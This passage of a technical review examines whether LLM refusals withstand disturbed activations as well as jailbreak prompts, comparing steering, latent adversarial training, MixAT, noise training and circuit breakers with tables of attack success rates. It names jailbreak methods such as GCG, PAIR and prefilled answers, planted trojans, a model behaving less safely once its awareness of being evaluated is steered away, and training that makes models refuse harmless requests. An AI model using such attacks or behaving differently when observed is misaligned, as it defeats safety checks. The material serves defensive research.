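Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. The zeroth-order steps add only about 13% to the training time, but they lowered the rates by at most 2.4 points, or about seven responses if the test has 300 requests, as the rates suggest. Kaya's results show that changes too small to affect the average rate can flip more labels than that.

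Selecting the sensitive layers didn't always help. When Liu and colleagues applied the zeroth-order steps to the whole model, the rate with 4-bit weights fell from 9.0% to 6.7%, a better result than with selected layers. The perplexity changed only from 10.3574 to 10.3580, so the steps had barely altered the model. A few weights may have rounded the other way, giving a version with different errors.

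Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz found that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection against noise. The table's results for activation noise are compatible with this finding. The additional training lowered the noise-free success rate, but noise at 0.10 still raised the rate by 14.4 points, compared with 15.0 before the training. With 4-bit weights, however, the increase shrank from 10.3 points to 2.3, so ordinary safety training can help against some disturbances.

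Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains from QuadA, which adds noise to the early layers during DPO. It is related to latent adversarial training, but its noise is random and set to the strength that had caused the most harmful responses. A second loss term rewards high cosine similarity between the first-layer activations of different prompts, to keep harmful prompts clustered together. For comparison, they trained the same ten models on the same 73,900 examples without noise. Under noise, those models gave harmful responses to between 35.6% and 81.2% of requests, compared with at most 1.1% after QuadA.

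This success looks fragile because harmful responses rose to between 22.1% and 62.4% when the training noise was 10% stronger. A method that produces general robustness shouldn't depend so heavily on the exact level of training noise, especially since Zhang and colleagues also report low rates across a wide range of noise in testing. The stronger noise may have disrupted training, but the paper doesn't establish this.

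QuadA also protected models against jailbreak prompts that weren't used in training. GCG, the optimized text described earlier, succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 36.0% of the time before training, 34.9% after DPO without noise, and 0.0% after QuadA. For an attack that hides the request in a word puzzle, the rates were 75.3%, 58.4% and 0.2%. But Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness only through perplexity, and a model that refused every request could still predict Wikipedia text well. Without a test on harmless requests, it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from wider margins and how much from refusing more often.

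## How robustness to activations differs from robustness to prompts

Training with noisy activations also made the QuadA models more resistant to jailbreak prompts, but neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. A perturbation can move an activation to any point, including points that no prompt can produce.

### Which activations a prompt can reach

Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 different prompts of 20 tokens. That is far too many to test, but these prompts still produce only a tiny fraction of the possible activations. Even if each of an activation's 4,096 numbers could take only two values, there would be about 10^1233 possible activations.

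Suppose activations lie on a line and prompts produce only the whole numbers. If the model refuses everywhere except between 2.3 and 2.6, every prompt gets a refusal, but the robust radius at 2 is only 0.3. If the model instead complies between 2.3 and 3.2, it complies with the prompt at 3, and a tester who tries only 0, 1, 2 and 4 will miss this. An activation test at 2 finds a radius of 0.3 in both cases, so it detects the weakness but doesn't show whether any prompt can exploit it.

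A wide radius at one prompt doesn't rule out failures further away. If activations lie on a line and the model complies only between 6.5 and 7.5, the radius for a prompt at 2 is 4.5, but a prompt at 7 still gets the model to comply.

A robust radius protects against a second prompt if that prompt's activations lie within it. This condition is simplest at the embedding layer, because the model computes all later activations from the embeddings. Suppose a model refuses prompt x and keeps refusing when every token's embedding changes by up to r. It then also refuses any prompt x′ of the same length for which

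‖e(x′_i) − e(x_i)‖ ≤ r for every token i,

where e is a token's embedding.

Few changes to a prompt are likely to be that small. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, estimated how far a similar guarantee extends in Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping one token for another has the same effect as changing an entry in the model's embedding table, so robustness to noise in the weights implies some robustness to swaps. Let p be the model's average safety score, from 0 to 1, under weight noise with standard deviation s. If D is the combined embedding distance of all the swaps, the score afterwards is at least approximately

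Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their values of p = 0.9 and s = 0.003, the bound stays above one half only if D is below about 0.004. Some swaps have very little effect, such as replacing a word's token with the version that includes a leading space, but most are too large. Rewrites that greatly change the number of tokens fall outside the guarantee altogether. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic, and it covers changes closer to typing errors than to jailbreaks.

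Training can widen the radius around the embeddings, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that this can also protect against adversarial prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) supports this with a proof that, in a simplified linear transformer, the upper limit on the error under attack falls as the training radius grows. But the inputs to that transformer are continuous vectors, so the proof doesn't cover the gaps between real prompts.

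### Steered activations match no prompt exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost never coincides with one that a prompt produces. For two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the ordinary activation of the other is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero, so finding one setting of the weights where the distance is non-zero completes the proof. The result covers random steering vectors and differences between average activations, such as the refusal direction. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

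An exact match is a very strict standard, however. A random point on the number line is almost never a fraction, yet fractions lie arbitrarily close to it. Refusal fails across whole regions of activation space, so a prompt only has to produce an activation somewhere in such a region. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close prompts can get to steered activations. Their statement that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" is therefore too strong if behaviour means compliance with a harmful request.

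They also searched for matching prompts in three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The search algorithm, SipIt, tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches the activation and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from undisturbed activations but failed at the first token for every steered activation. This failure is weak evidence, because no text precedes the first token, so its activation can take only one value for each token in the vocabulary.

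When Mishra and colleagues picked the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back. So the model had stopped refusing at activations that were still closer to the refused prompt than to the alternatives in the search.

Prompts can also make a model comply without moving its activations toward the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct became much more likely to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. This model seems to comply in several regions of activation space, and prompts and steering can lead to different ones.

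Direct control over the embeddings removes the limits of the vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that some set of input vectors can then produce almost any output of a typical transformer. In simplified form, each part of a layer computes

g(x) = x + f(norm(x)).

Normalization keeps the input to f within a bounded region, so the output of f has some maximum length M. To reach a target y, the input must satisfy x = y − f(norm(x)). The right-hand side always lies within M of y, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution.

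The same argument works from any layer onwards. So a transformer of this kind can't refuse at every possible activation, and local robustness can hold only within a finite radius. The transformer could still refuse every harmful prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their theorems don't directly apply to prompts, and that a suitable input may exist but be impractical to find.

### How jailbreaks move activations

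Adding a jailbreak to a plain request shifts the model's activation by some vector δ, so researchers can compare the jailbreak's effect with that of a steering vector. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured these shifts in Vicuna-13B for 24 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The shifts clustered by type. For example, the shifts from prompts that gave the model an evil persona were close together, as were those from some prompts that imposed rules about writing style.

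Averaging the shifts for one type of jailbreak gives a jailbreak vector. The vectors for the more effective types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted the vectors from the model's activations while it answered. Subtracting the vector for an effective type stopped most attacks, including those of other types, while subtracting a random vector of equal length left 79% successful on average.

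This suggests that different jailbreaks partly share a mechanism. But translating a request into Italian, one of the controls, almost never worked as a jailbreak, and subtracting the Italian vector still lowered the average success rate to 38%. Some of the protection may therefore come from removing a component that many reworded prompts share, whether or not they get past the model's refusals.

Arditi and colleagues found that GCG suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses this finding to detect jailbreaks. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), the three most successful suffixes greatly lowered the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, while the three least successful hardly changed it. Suffixes that worked on more prompts also caused larger shifts perpendicular to that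 direction. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also accepts images, moved activations further along a jailbreak direction than refused inputs did.

These findings are compatible with the large distances that Mishra and colleagues measured, because two activations can have the same low component along the refusal direction and still differ along thousands of other directions.

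### A boundary around refused requests

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It examines the last token's activation in Vicuna-7B for 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts, using seven jailbreak methods. Earlier studies had used about 100 prompts of each type and found a straight boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. This study used 5,000 of each and found that the two groups overlapped.

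In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and most jailbreaks fell outside it. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary. The jailbreaks moved activations most in the low and middle layers.

They shifted activations by a distance r in random directions to test whether leaving the cluster ends refusals. The model blocked over 99% of harmful requests at r = 0 and fewer as r grew. At the first layer, the rate fell most sharply between r = 10 and r = 20. The steepest fall came at larger distances in later layers, which they interpret as a wider safety boundary. But activations usually get longer in later layers, so the boundary could be no further away relative to the activation's length.

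Randomly shifting a refused activation out of its neighbourhood can end the refusal, but this connects the two kinds of robustness only loosely, because jailbreaks don't move activations in random directions. The boundary of the region of refused requests also doesn't account for every successful jailbreak, since for some methods nearly 40% of the activations lay inside that region.

Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a defence, Activation Boundary Defense. It changes a coordinate x of the activation to

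x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ,

where μ is the average coordinate at that layer. With suitable values of α and β, coordinates near the average hardly change, while extreme ones move back towards it. An automatic search chose the settings and a small number of layers, such as 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that each model handled safely under four jailbreak methods.

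| Jailbreak method | Vicuna-7B | With defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimized text) | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN (optimized text) | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception (fixed template) | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The abstract reports an average success rate of over 98%. In this table, Llama-2 averages 98%, but Vicuna averages only 69.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute Vicuna's weaker results to its limited safety training, which leaves it with a less clear boundary. They tuned the defence on GCG prompts, which probably contributed to the perfect scores against GCG.

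A competing defence, Intention Analysis, reached 100% in all eight tests, but it lowered Vicuna's average answer-quality score from 3.28 to 2.69 out of 5 and nearly doubled its response time. With Activation Boundary Defense, the score was 3.33 and there was almost no added delay, so this defence doesn't seem to work by making the model refuse ordinary requests.

The defence only partly supports the boundary theory. Its formula uses one average for all the coordinates in a layer, so it limits extreme values in general instead of moving activations specifically towards refused requests. Its success suggests that many jailbreaks depend on unusually large coordinates. Researchers would have to repeat the random shifts with the defence in place to find out whether it also increases local robustness.

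### Models and defences that differ on the two tests

If activation tests and prompt tests measured the same weakness, they should rank models similarly. Gu and colleagues published both kinds of result for six models. The GCG column shows the prompt test results, and the other columns show the effect of random noise in the activations.

| Model | GCG | Any-layer rate | Peak-layer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
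| Llama-3.2-3B base | 22% | 96% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20% | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 27% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37% | 80% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 38% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14% | 92% | 42% |

GCG succeeded far more often on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the any-layer rate was higher for Llama. This reversal is weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness differ because Llama has four more layers at which noise can succeed, and the two models' peak-layer rates are almost equal. Across all six models, GCG's success rate has a correlation of −0.28 with the any-layer rate and 0.39 with the peak-layer rate, but with so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

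A defence can also protect against one kind of disturbance much more than the other. Mishra and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version trained with latent adversarial training, using 572 harmful requests. They either forced the response to begin with "Here" or steered the activations against the refusal direction.

| Model | No attack | Response starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
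| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Version with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The difference in the second row is too large to be due to chance. However, the 0% comes from a single, simple attack, so it doesn't prove that the model resists prompts in general. That attack also requires control over the start of the response, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the 91% could include gibberish or unusually worded refusals. The steering may also have been stronger than the perturbations used in training, in which case the model could still be robust to smaller ones.

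### Who can disturb activations

Direct access to a model's activations usually requires its weights or a service that exposes some control over the activations. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) consider models with open or leaked weights and models that users can fine-tune through a service. Other people can also disturb activations, sometimes by accident.

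| Who | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Anyone with open or leaked weights | Any weight or activation |
| Users of a steering service | Activations, along the directions and at the strengths that the service allows |
| Users of a fine-tuning service | Weights, and through them activations |
| Engineers who compress a model | Weights and activations, through errors whose direction they don't choose |
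| Developers, and auditors with internal access | Any activation, for testing |
| Users with only a text interface | Activations that some prompt can produce |

Someone who has the weights and wants to remove a model's refusals has no reason to use a small perturbation, because they can remove the refusal direction completely or retrain the model. Che and colleagues trained hazardous biology knowledge out of models, then recovered much of it within 16 further training steps from every version that remained generally useful. A small robust radius therefore adds little to what such a person can already do.

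Local robustness matters more when something limits the size of the disturbance. For instance, a steering service could cap the strength of its vectors, and a company that compresses a model wants it to keep refusing harmful requests despite rounding errors. In both cases, a large enough radius of robustness would prevent failures that a smaller one allows.

### Do activation tests exaggerate the risk?

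The last row of the table supports an objection to activation tests. Most people use closed models only through text, so a failure at an activation they can't produce with text creates no direct risk from their use. Mishra and colleagues argue that researchers often treat success with steering as evidence that prompts could do the same, and they recommend reporting steering and prompt results separately.

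They are right that a vulnerability to changes in activations doesn't imply a vulnerability to prompts. In the number-line example, a gap between 2.3 and 2.6 is harmless to anyone limited to whole numbers. But their theorem doesn't show that real gaps are harmless, because it rules out only prompts that reproduce the perturbed activations exactly. When a perturbation ends a refusal, there may or may not be a prompt with nearby activations that has the same effect.

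Che and colleagues defend activation tests by comparing them to the engineering practice of designing buildings to withstand several times the load they should ever carry. Testers can't try every prompt, so a model's worst failure may be worse than any they find. Activation tests disturb the model more strongly, so they might reveal weaknesses that prompt tests miss. But the comparison works best when the test load resembles the real one, and a steering vector may disturb a model in a way that no prompt does. Their defense therefore depends on whether activation tests predict failures under new prompts.

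Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained with eight methods to remove biology knowledge. They tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including optimized perturbations of embeddings and hidden activations. Across the models, the success of both kinds of perturbation correlated with the success of the best prompt attack. They also used regression to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from the results of four attacks. The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks, which increased the explained variance from 59% to 69%.

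The improvement is useful but modest, and its implications for refusal are limited. All 65 models came from one original, and 64 of them were successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they aren't independent. The correlations were weaker for a separate prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and the clearest ones came from pruning and harmless fine-tuning, which change the weights. Refusal also differs from losing knowledge, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear evidence that tampering correlated reliably with their five prompt attacks. Tampering did correlate well with another attack, spread over several turns of conversation, but nine models are too few to be conclusive.

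Developers can also use activation tests to look for failures that ordinary prompts don't trigger. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic found almost no unsafe responses from Claude 4.5 in standard safety tests. When it used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, and one vector produced a misalignment rate of 8%. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in normal use, which is a good reason to test a closed model's activations. But the steering may also have disrupted the model in other ways, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how often users would see misaligned behaviour.

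For closed models, then, activation tests are more useful for finding possible weaknesses than for measuring the risk from users. A sensible next step after finding a fragile direction is to search for prompts that move activations along it. Researchers could also measure how far ordinary rewordings and known jailbreaks shift activations, then test perturbations of the same size and direction. A failure under those conditions would be much more relevant to the risk from users who have only a text interface than a failure under random noise with the same norm as the activation.

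## Training models to refuse under disturbed activations

Ordinary safety training computes its loss only at the activations that training prompts produce. Latent adversarial training instead computes the loss at activations disturbed to make the model's response as bad as possible. In principle, this directly increases the size of disturbance that refusal can withstand, but most tests of the method have used prompts rather than disturbed activations, so there is much less evidence on whether it makes refusal locally robust.

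### One training step

Let f be the layers up to the chosen one, g the remaining layers, and ε the greatest length allowed for a perturbation. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the objective as

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where θ stands for the weights, x is a prompt and y is the response the model ought to give. For a harmful prompt, y is a refusal.

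Each training step solves the inner problem first. The software runs the prompt up to the chosen layer and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. It moves δ a short way along the gradient, which raises the loss, and shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer. After several rounds of this procedure, called projected gradient descent, the software holds δ fixed and updates the weights to make the refusal more probable at f(x) + δ.

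The linear example shows why this should help. The worst perturbation lowers the refusal score by ε‖w‖, so the loss becomes −log σ(w·h + b − ε‖w‖). In an earlier case, the score was 4.6 and ‖w‖ was 20, so the ordinary loss was only 0.01 but the margin was 0.23. With ε = 1, the worst perturbation lowers the score to −15.4 and raises the loss to 15.4. To bring the loss back to 0.01, training must make w·h + b exceed ε‖w‖ by 4.6. The margin is then ε + 4.6/‖w‖, which is larger than ε. In a real network, the search can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss shows only that the model withstands the perturbations the search found.

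If the perturbation bound ε is very small, the model may already refuse harmful prompts under every allowed perturbation, so it learns nothing from the training. If ε is too large, the objective can require conflicting outputs from the same activation. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt produce activations a distance D apart. When ε is at least D, the search can move the harmful activation exactly onto the harmless one, and the later layers can't both refuse and answer at that point. Training can resolve this only by changing the earlier layers so that the two activations move apart, or by refusing both prompts, so a large bound may make the model refuse harmless requests.

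The choice of layer to perturb matters because only the layers after it can learn to tolerate the perturbation. A perturbation of size ε is also smaller relative to the activations in later layers, where activations are usually longer. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and settled on fairly early ones in transformers, such as layer 4 of 32. They describe the method as sensitive to the layer and found no principled way to choose ε. Measuring the perturbation's length relative to each coordinate's usual spread made no clear difference.

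### The first tests in language models

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers don't foresee, rather than against people who can alter activations. They used perturbed activations to imitate problems for which they had no example prompts. They tested an image classifier, a classifier for descriptions of injuries, and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before the defensive training, they planted trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) in each model.

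Casper and colleagues compared their latent method, which searches for harmful perturbations of a hidden layer, with perturbations of the input or embeddings and with random hidden-layer perturbations of the same length. At the best layer, the latent method usually gave a better combination of ordinary performance and robustness than either alternative. By their summary measure, the advantage was large for images but only about 1% for the text classifier. In Llama-2, the latent method was better at removing trojans with one dataset, while embedding perturbations were better with the other. Some runs of every method made a trojan more persistent, although the training data contained no triggers. They didn't test jailbreaks.

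Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the method to refusal. Their version is targeted, which means that the search looks for a perturbation that produces a particular harmful answer. If c is a refusal and r a harmful answer, the search minimizes

−log p(r | x, δ) − log[1 − p(c | x, δ)],

and the weight update then minimizes the same expression with c and r exchanged. A further term, computed without perturbations, keeps the model's behaviour on harmless conversations close to the original. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own bound, and only at the tokens of the prompt.

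They also used the method to remove trojans and to make models forget dangerous knowledge. In five models with planted triggers, DPO alone mostly failed to remove the harmful behaviour, while DPO with latent perturbations greatly reduced it in all five. The forgetting could be partly reversed. After retraining on just two examples of the removed material, models that had forgotten with latent perturbations regained about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% for models that had forgotten without them.

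### What the perturbations add to refusal training

These methods also train the model further to refuse, so a fair test needs a control with the same refusal training but no perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues included such a control, and the table shows the attack success rates they reported for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs for each trained version.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
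|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (optimized text) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (optimized text) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

In the last four rows, refusal training alone accounts for 80% to 93% of the improvement. Adding perturbations removed much of the remaining vulnerability. They made the clearest difference against PAIR, where refusal training alone seems to have made the model slightly worse. Small differences are uncertain because of the judge's errors. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the responses it flagged weren't harmful. The last column combines perturbations of the embeddings and hidden layers, so the hidden layers' contribution can't be separated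 out for this model.

The latent method needed about nine times as much computation as refusal training, but far less than R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts and keeps optimizing them as it goes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

None of these tests disturbed the activations of the finished model. In the earlier experiment by Mishra and colleagues, steering still stopped most refusals in a model trained with latent adversarial training. The steering may have been stronger than the disturbances allowed in training, but the result shows that resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of resistance to steering.

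The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests than the first test suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the trained Llama-3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retested the released model on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, such as how to kill a Python process. The trained model complied with 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original model. The trained model complied with all 40 requests in an easier test, so a developer who used only easy questions would have missed the problem.

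### Perturbations around rephrased prompts

Most rewordings of a prompt lie far outside a small ball around its embeddings. Dékány and colleagues therefore moved the centre of the ball. Their method, MixAT, first rewrites a harmful request x with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then searches for a bad perturbation of the rewritten prompt's embeddings. The training inputs come from the set

{x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

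Half of the training batches use perturbed activations from the original request instead of a rewording, because models trained only on rewordings can become less reliable at refusing plain requests.

The tests used 40 HarmBench requests, each sent to every model directly and with six jailbreak methods. The table's second column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the seven attempts succeeded. All figures are for Llama-3-8B.

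| Training | Any attempt | GCG | PAIR | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 98.0% | 60.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 82.5% | 7.5% | 70.0% | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Latent adversarial training, released model | 40.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 63.6% | 58.3% |
| Latent adversarial training, repeated | 67.5% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 84.4% | 55.9% |
| Rewordings without perturbations | 70.0% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 84.4% | 60.2% |
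| MixAT | 25.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 59.1% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 15.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.6% | 58.5% |

Training on perturbed embeddings sharply reduced the success of GCG but did nothing against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Training on rewordings protected against PAIR but not GCG. Combining the two works better than either alone, and applying the perturbations to the rewordings, as MixAT does, also seems to help. When a model was trained on rewordings and perturbations separately, at least one attempt succeeded for 37.5% of requests, compared with 25.0% for MixAT, although the difference is only five requests.

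Updating the training attacks as the model changed had a larger effect. The rate was 25.0% with updating and 52.5% when Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance from the original model. A model can apparently learn to withstand a fixed set of perturbations while remaining vulnerable to others, so there is reason to distrust tests that reuse the training perturbations.

The Llama model trained with MixAT resisted attacks but answered only 40% of the harmless requests in XSTest. This matters because a model that refused everything would score 0% in the attack columns. Dékány and colleagues claim the best combination of robustness and usefulness, but the released latent model answered many more harmless requests and did better on a test of conversation quality. The claim is more convincing for Zephyr-7B, where MixAT lowered the attack success rate for any attempt from 100%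 to 15.0% and the model still answered 74.0% of the XSTest requests.

Latent adversarial training was also hard to reproduce. Using the public code, Dékány and colleagues couldn't match the robustness of the released Llama model. On Zephyr-7B, one version of the training left the attack success rate for any attempt at 97.5%. The other lowered it to 52.5% but reduced the MMLU score from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. The method can work, but a developer can't assume that the same training setup will work on another model.

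Cost is less of an obstacle. Training Llama-3-8B on a single GPU took about 85 minutes and $7 with the latent method, and 100 minutes and $8 with MixAT. Adding GCG prompts raised this to almost 13 hours and $64. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the cost of the latent method by updating fewer parameters, but it tests only classifiers and leaves open-ended generation to future work.

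### Training on random noise

Gu and colleagues trained models with the same kind of random noise that had undone their refusals, a method they call layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT). Each training example comes from their benchmark and consists of a request, a layer at which noise had produced an unsafe response, and the model's original safe response. During training, LAPT adds random noise at that layer and updates the weights to make the safe response more probable. LAPT does not search for damaging perturbations, so it minimizes the average loss over random directions rather than the worst-case loss given above.

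The training is very short. It runs for 20 steps and uses between 40 and 160 examples, depending on how the four GPUs divide the work. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took 57 seconds. Gu and colleagues then averaged the new weights with the original ones:

θ = λ · θ(trained) + (1 − λ) · θ(original).

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) within 5 percentage points of the original. The table shows results on the held-out part of the benchmark and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

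| Model | λ | Peak-layer rate | Weakest layer | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 0.2 | 33% → 20% | 17 → 16 | 39% → 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 9 → 7 | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.3 | 44% → 25% | 27 → 14 | 65% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 14 → 19 | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.2 | 40% → 20% | 23 → 15 | 41% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 17 → 14 | 82% → 79% |

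The peak-layer rate fell in all six models, but only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The averaging may explain this, because the final model contains only a tenth of the change from training. The two models with a λ of 0.5 improved by 32 and 23 points. A λ as low as 0.1 also suggests that the training itself damaged the model. If Gu and colleagues tried λ in steps of 0.1, accuracy on CommonsenseQA must have dropped by more than 5 points at 0.2, although it was unchanged at 0.1. They don't report results for the trained weights before averaging, so it isn't clear how much robustness the averaging removed.

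#### Noise or extra practice at refusing

The improvement could come from the additional refusals in the training data rather than the noise. Gu and colleagues could have tested this, because they also fine-tuned models on the same examples without noise, but they compared only training time and memory, not robustness.

Zhang and colleagues did compare QuadA, the noise-based method described earlier, with ordinary training on the same data. Ordinary training left models far more vulnerable to noise, so noise during training can have an effect of its own. But QuadA used an additional loss term and far more data than LAPT, so its result doesn't carry over to 20 steps of LAPT.

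The test requests may also have appeared in the training data. Each benchmark case pairs one of the same 100 AdvBench requests with one layer, and Gu and colleagues used 60% of the cases for training and 40% for testing. They don't mention keeping all the cases for a given request in the same part, so a model could have been trained to refuse a request with noise at layer 12 and then tested on the same request with noise at layer 13.

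Gu and colleagues included a test on other requests in the 2025 version of the paper but left it out of the 2026 version. On the 420 remaining AdvBench requests, the attack success rate fell from 7.4% to 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 45.5% to 44.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On HEx-PHI, a separate set, it fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen and from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama. It isn't clear whether this test included noise. If it didn't, the large drop for Qwen suggests that LAPT strengthens refusals in general, which extra safety training without noise might also do.

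Neither version tests unfamiliar perturbations. The test noise has the same distribution and length as the training noise, and Gu and colleagues didn't rerun their own gradient-based perturbation, which had been much more effective against instruct models. In the linear picture, a drop in the failure rate under random noise from 36% to 13% would mean that the margin had roughly tripled, from about 0.6% to 1.8% of the activation's length. A perturbation of 2% of that length in the right direction would still end the refusal.

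They didn't measure refusals of harmless requests either. CommonsenseQA and GSM8K consist of ordinary questions that give a model little reason to refuse, so a model could keep its scores on both and still refuse many requests that merely sound dangerous.

#### The moving weak point

The weakest layer changed in all six models. Gu and colleagues concede that LAPT may lead to "whack-a-mole", in which fragility returns at another layer after each repair. Their data give only weak support for this, since the weakest layer also varied between tests of the same untrained model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate reached 35% at the peak and also just before and just after it, so the peak's position was largely a matter of chance.

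The rates also fell at most layers, including ones where training had not added noise. If training had only moved the fragility to other layers, the rate should have risen at some of them. A more serious possibility is that the remaining weakness lies in directions that random noise rarely tests, and comparing layers under random noise can't detect that.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, don't train the model to refuse under a perturbation. They change the activations that go with harmful text so that the model can't continue it. Let h be the original model's activation on a harmful text and h′ the activation of the model in training. The main loss term is

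max(0, cos(h, h′)),

which is lowest when the two activations are perpendicular or point in opposite directions. A second term keeps activations on harmless text, and on refusals, close to the original ones. After training, activations on harmful text had turned away from their original direction and often become much longer. Leaving refusals out of the second term made models more robust but less capable.

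When a circuit breaker takes effect, the model usually produces incoherent text. This prevents harm but isn't a refusal, so under the definition used here, even a successful circuit breaker doesn't make refusal locally robust and can only make the absence of harmful output robust.

The defence works fairly well against prompt-based attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on only 10 of 520 AdvBench requests, with up to 200 optimized suffixes tried on each. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) found that circuit breakers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped nearly all attacks that relied on the prompt alone and more than half of those that restricted the output format. Attacks that combined both methods still succeeded. According to the paper, the misleading prompt keeps the harmful activation from forming, so the circuit breaker has nothing to redirect.

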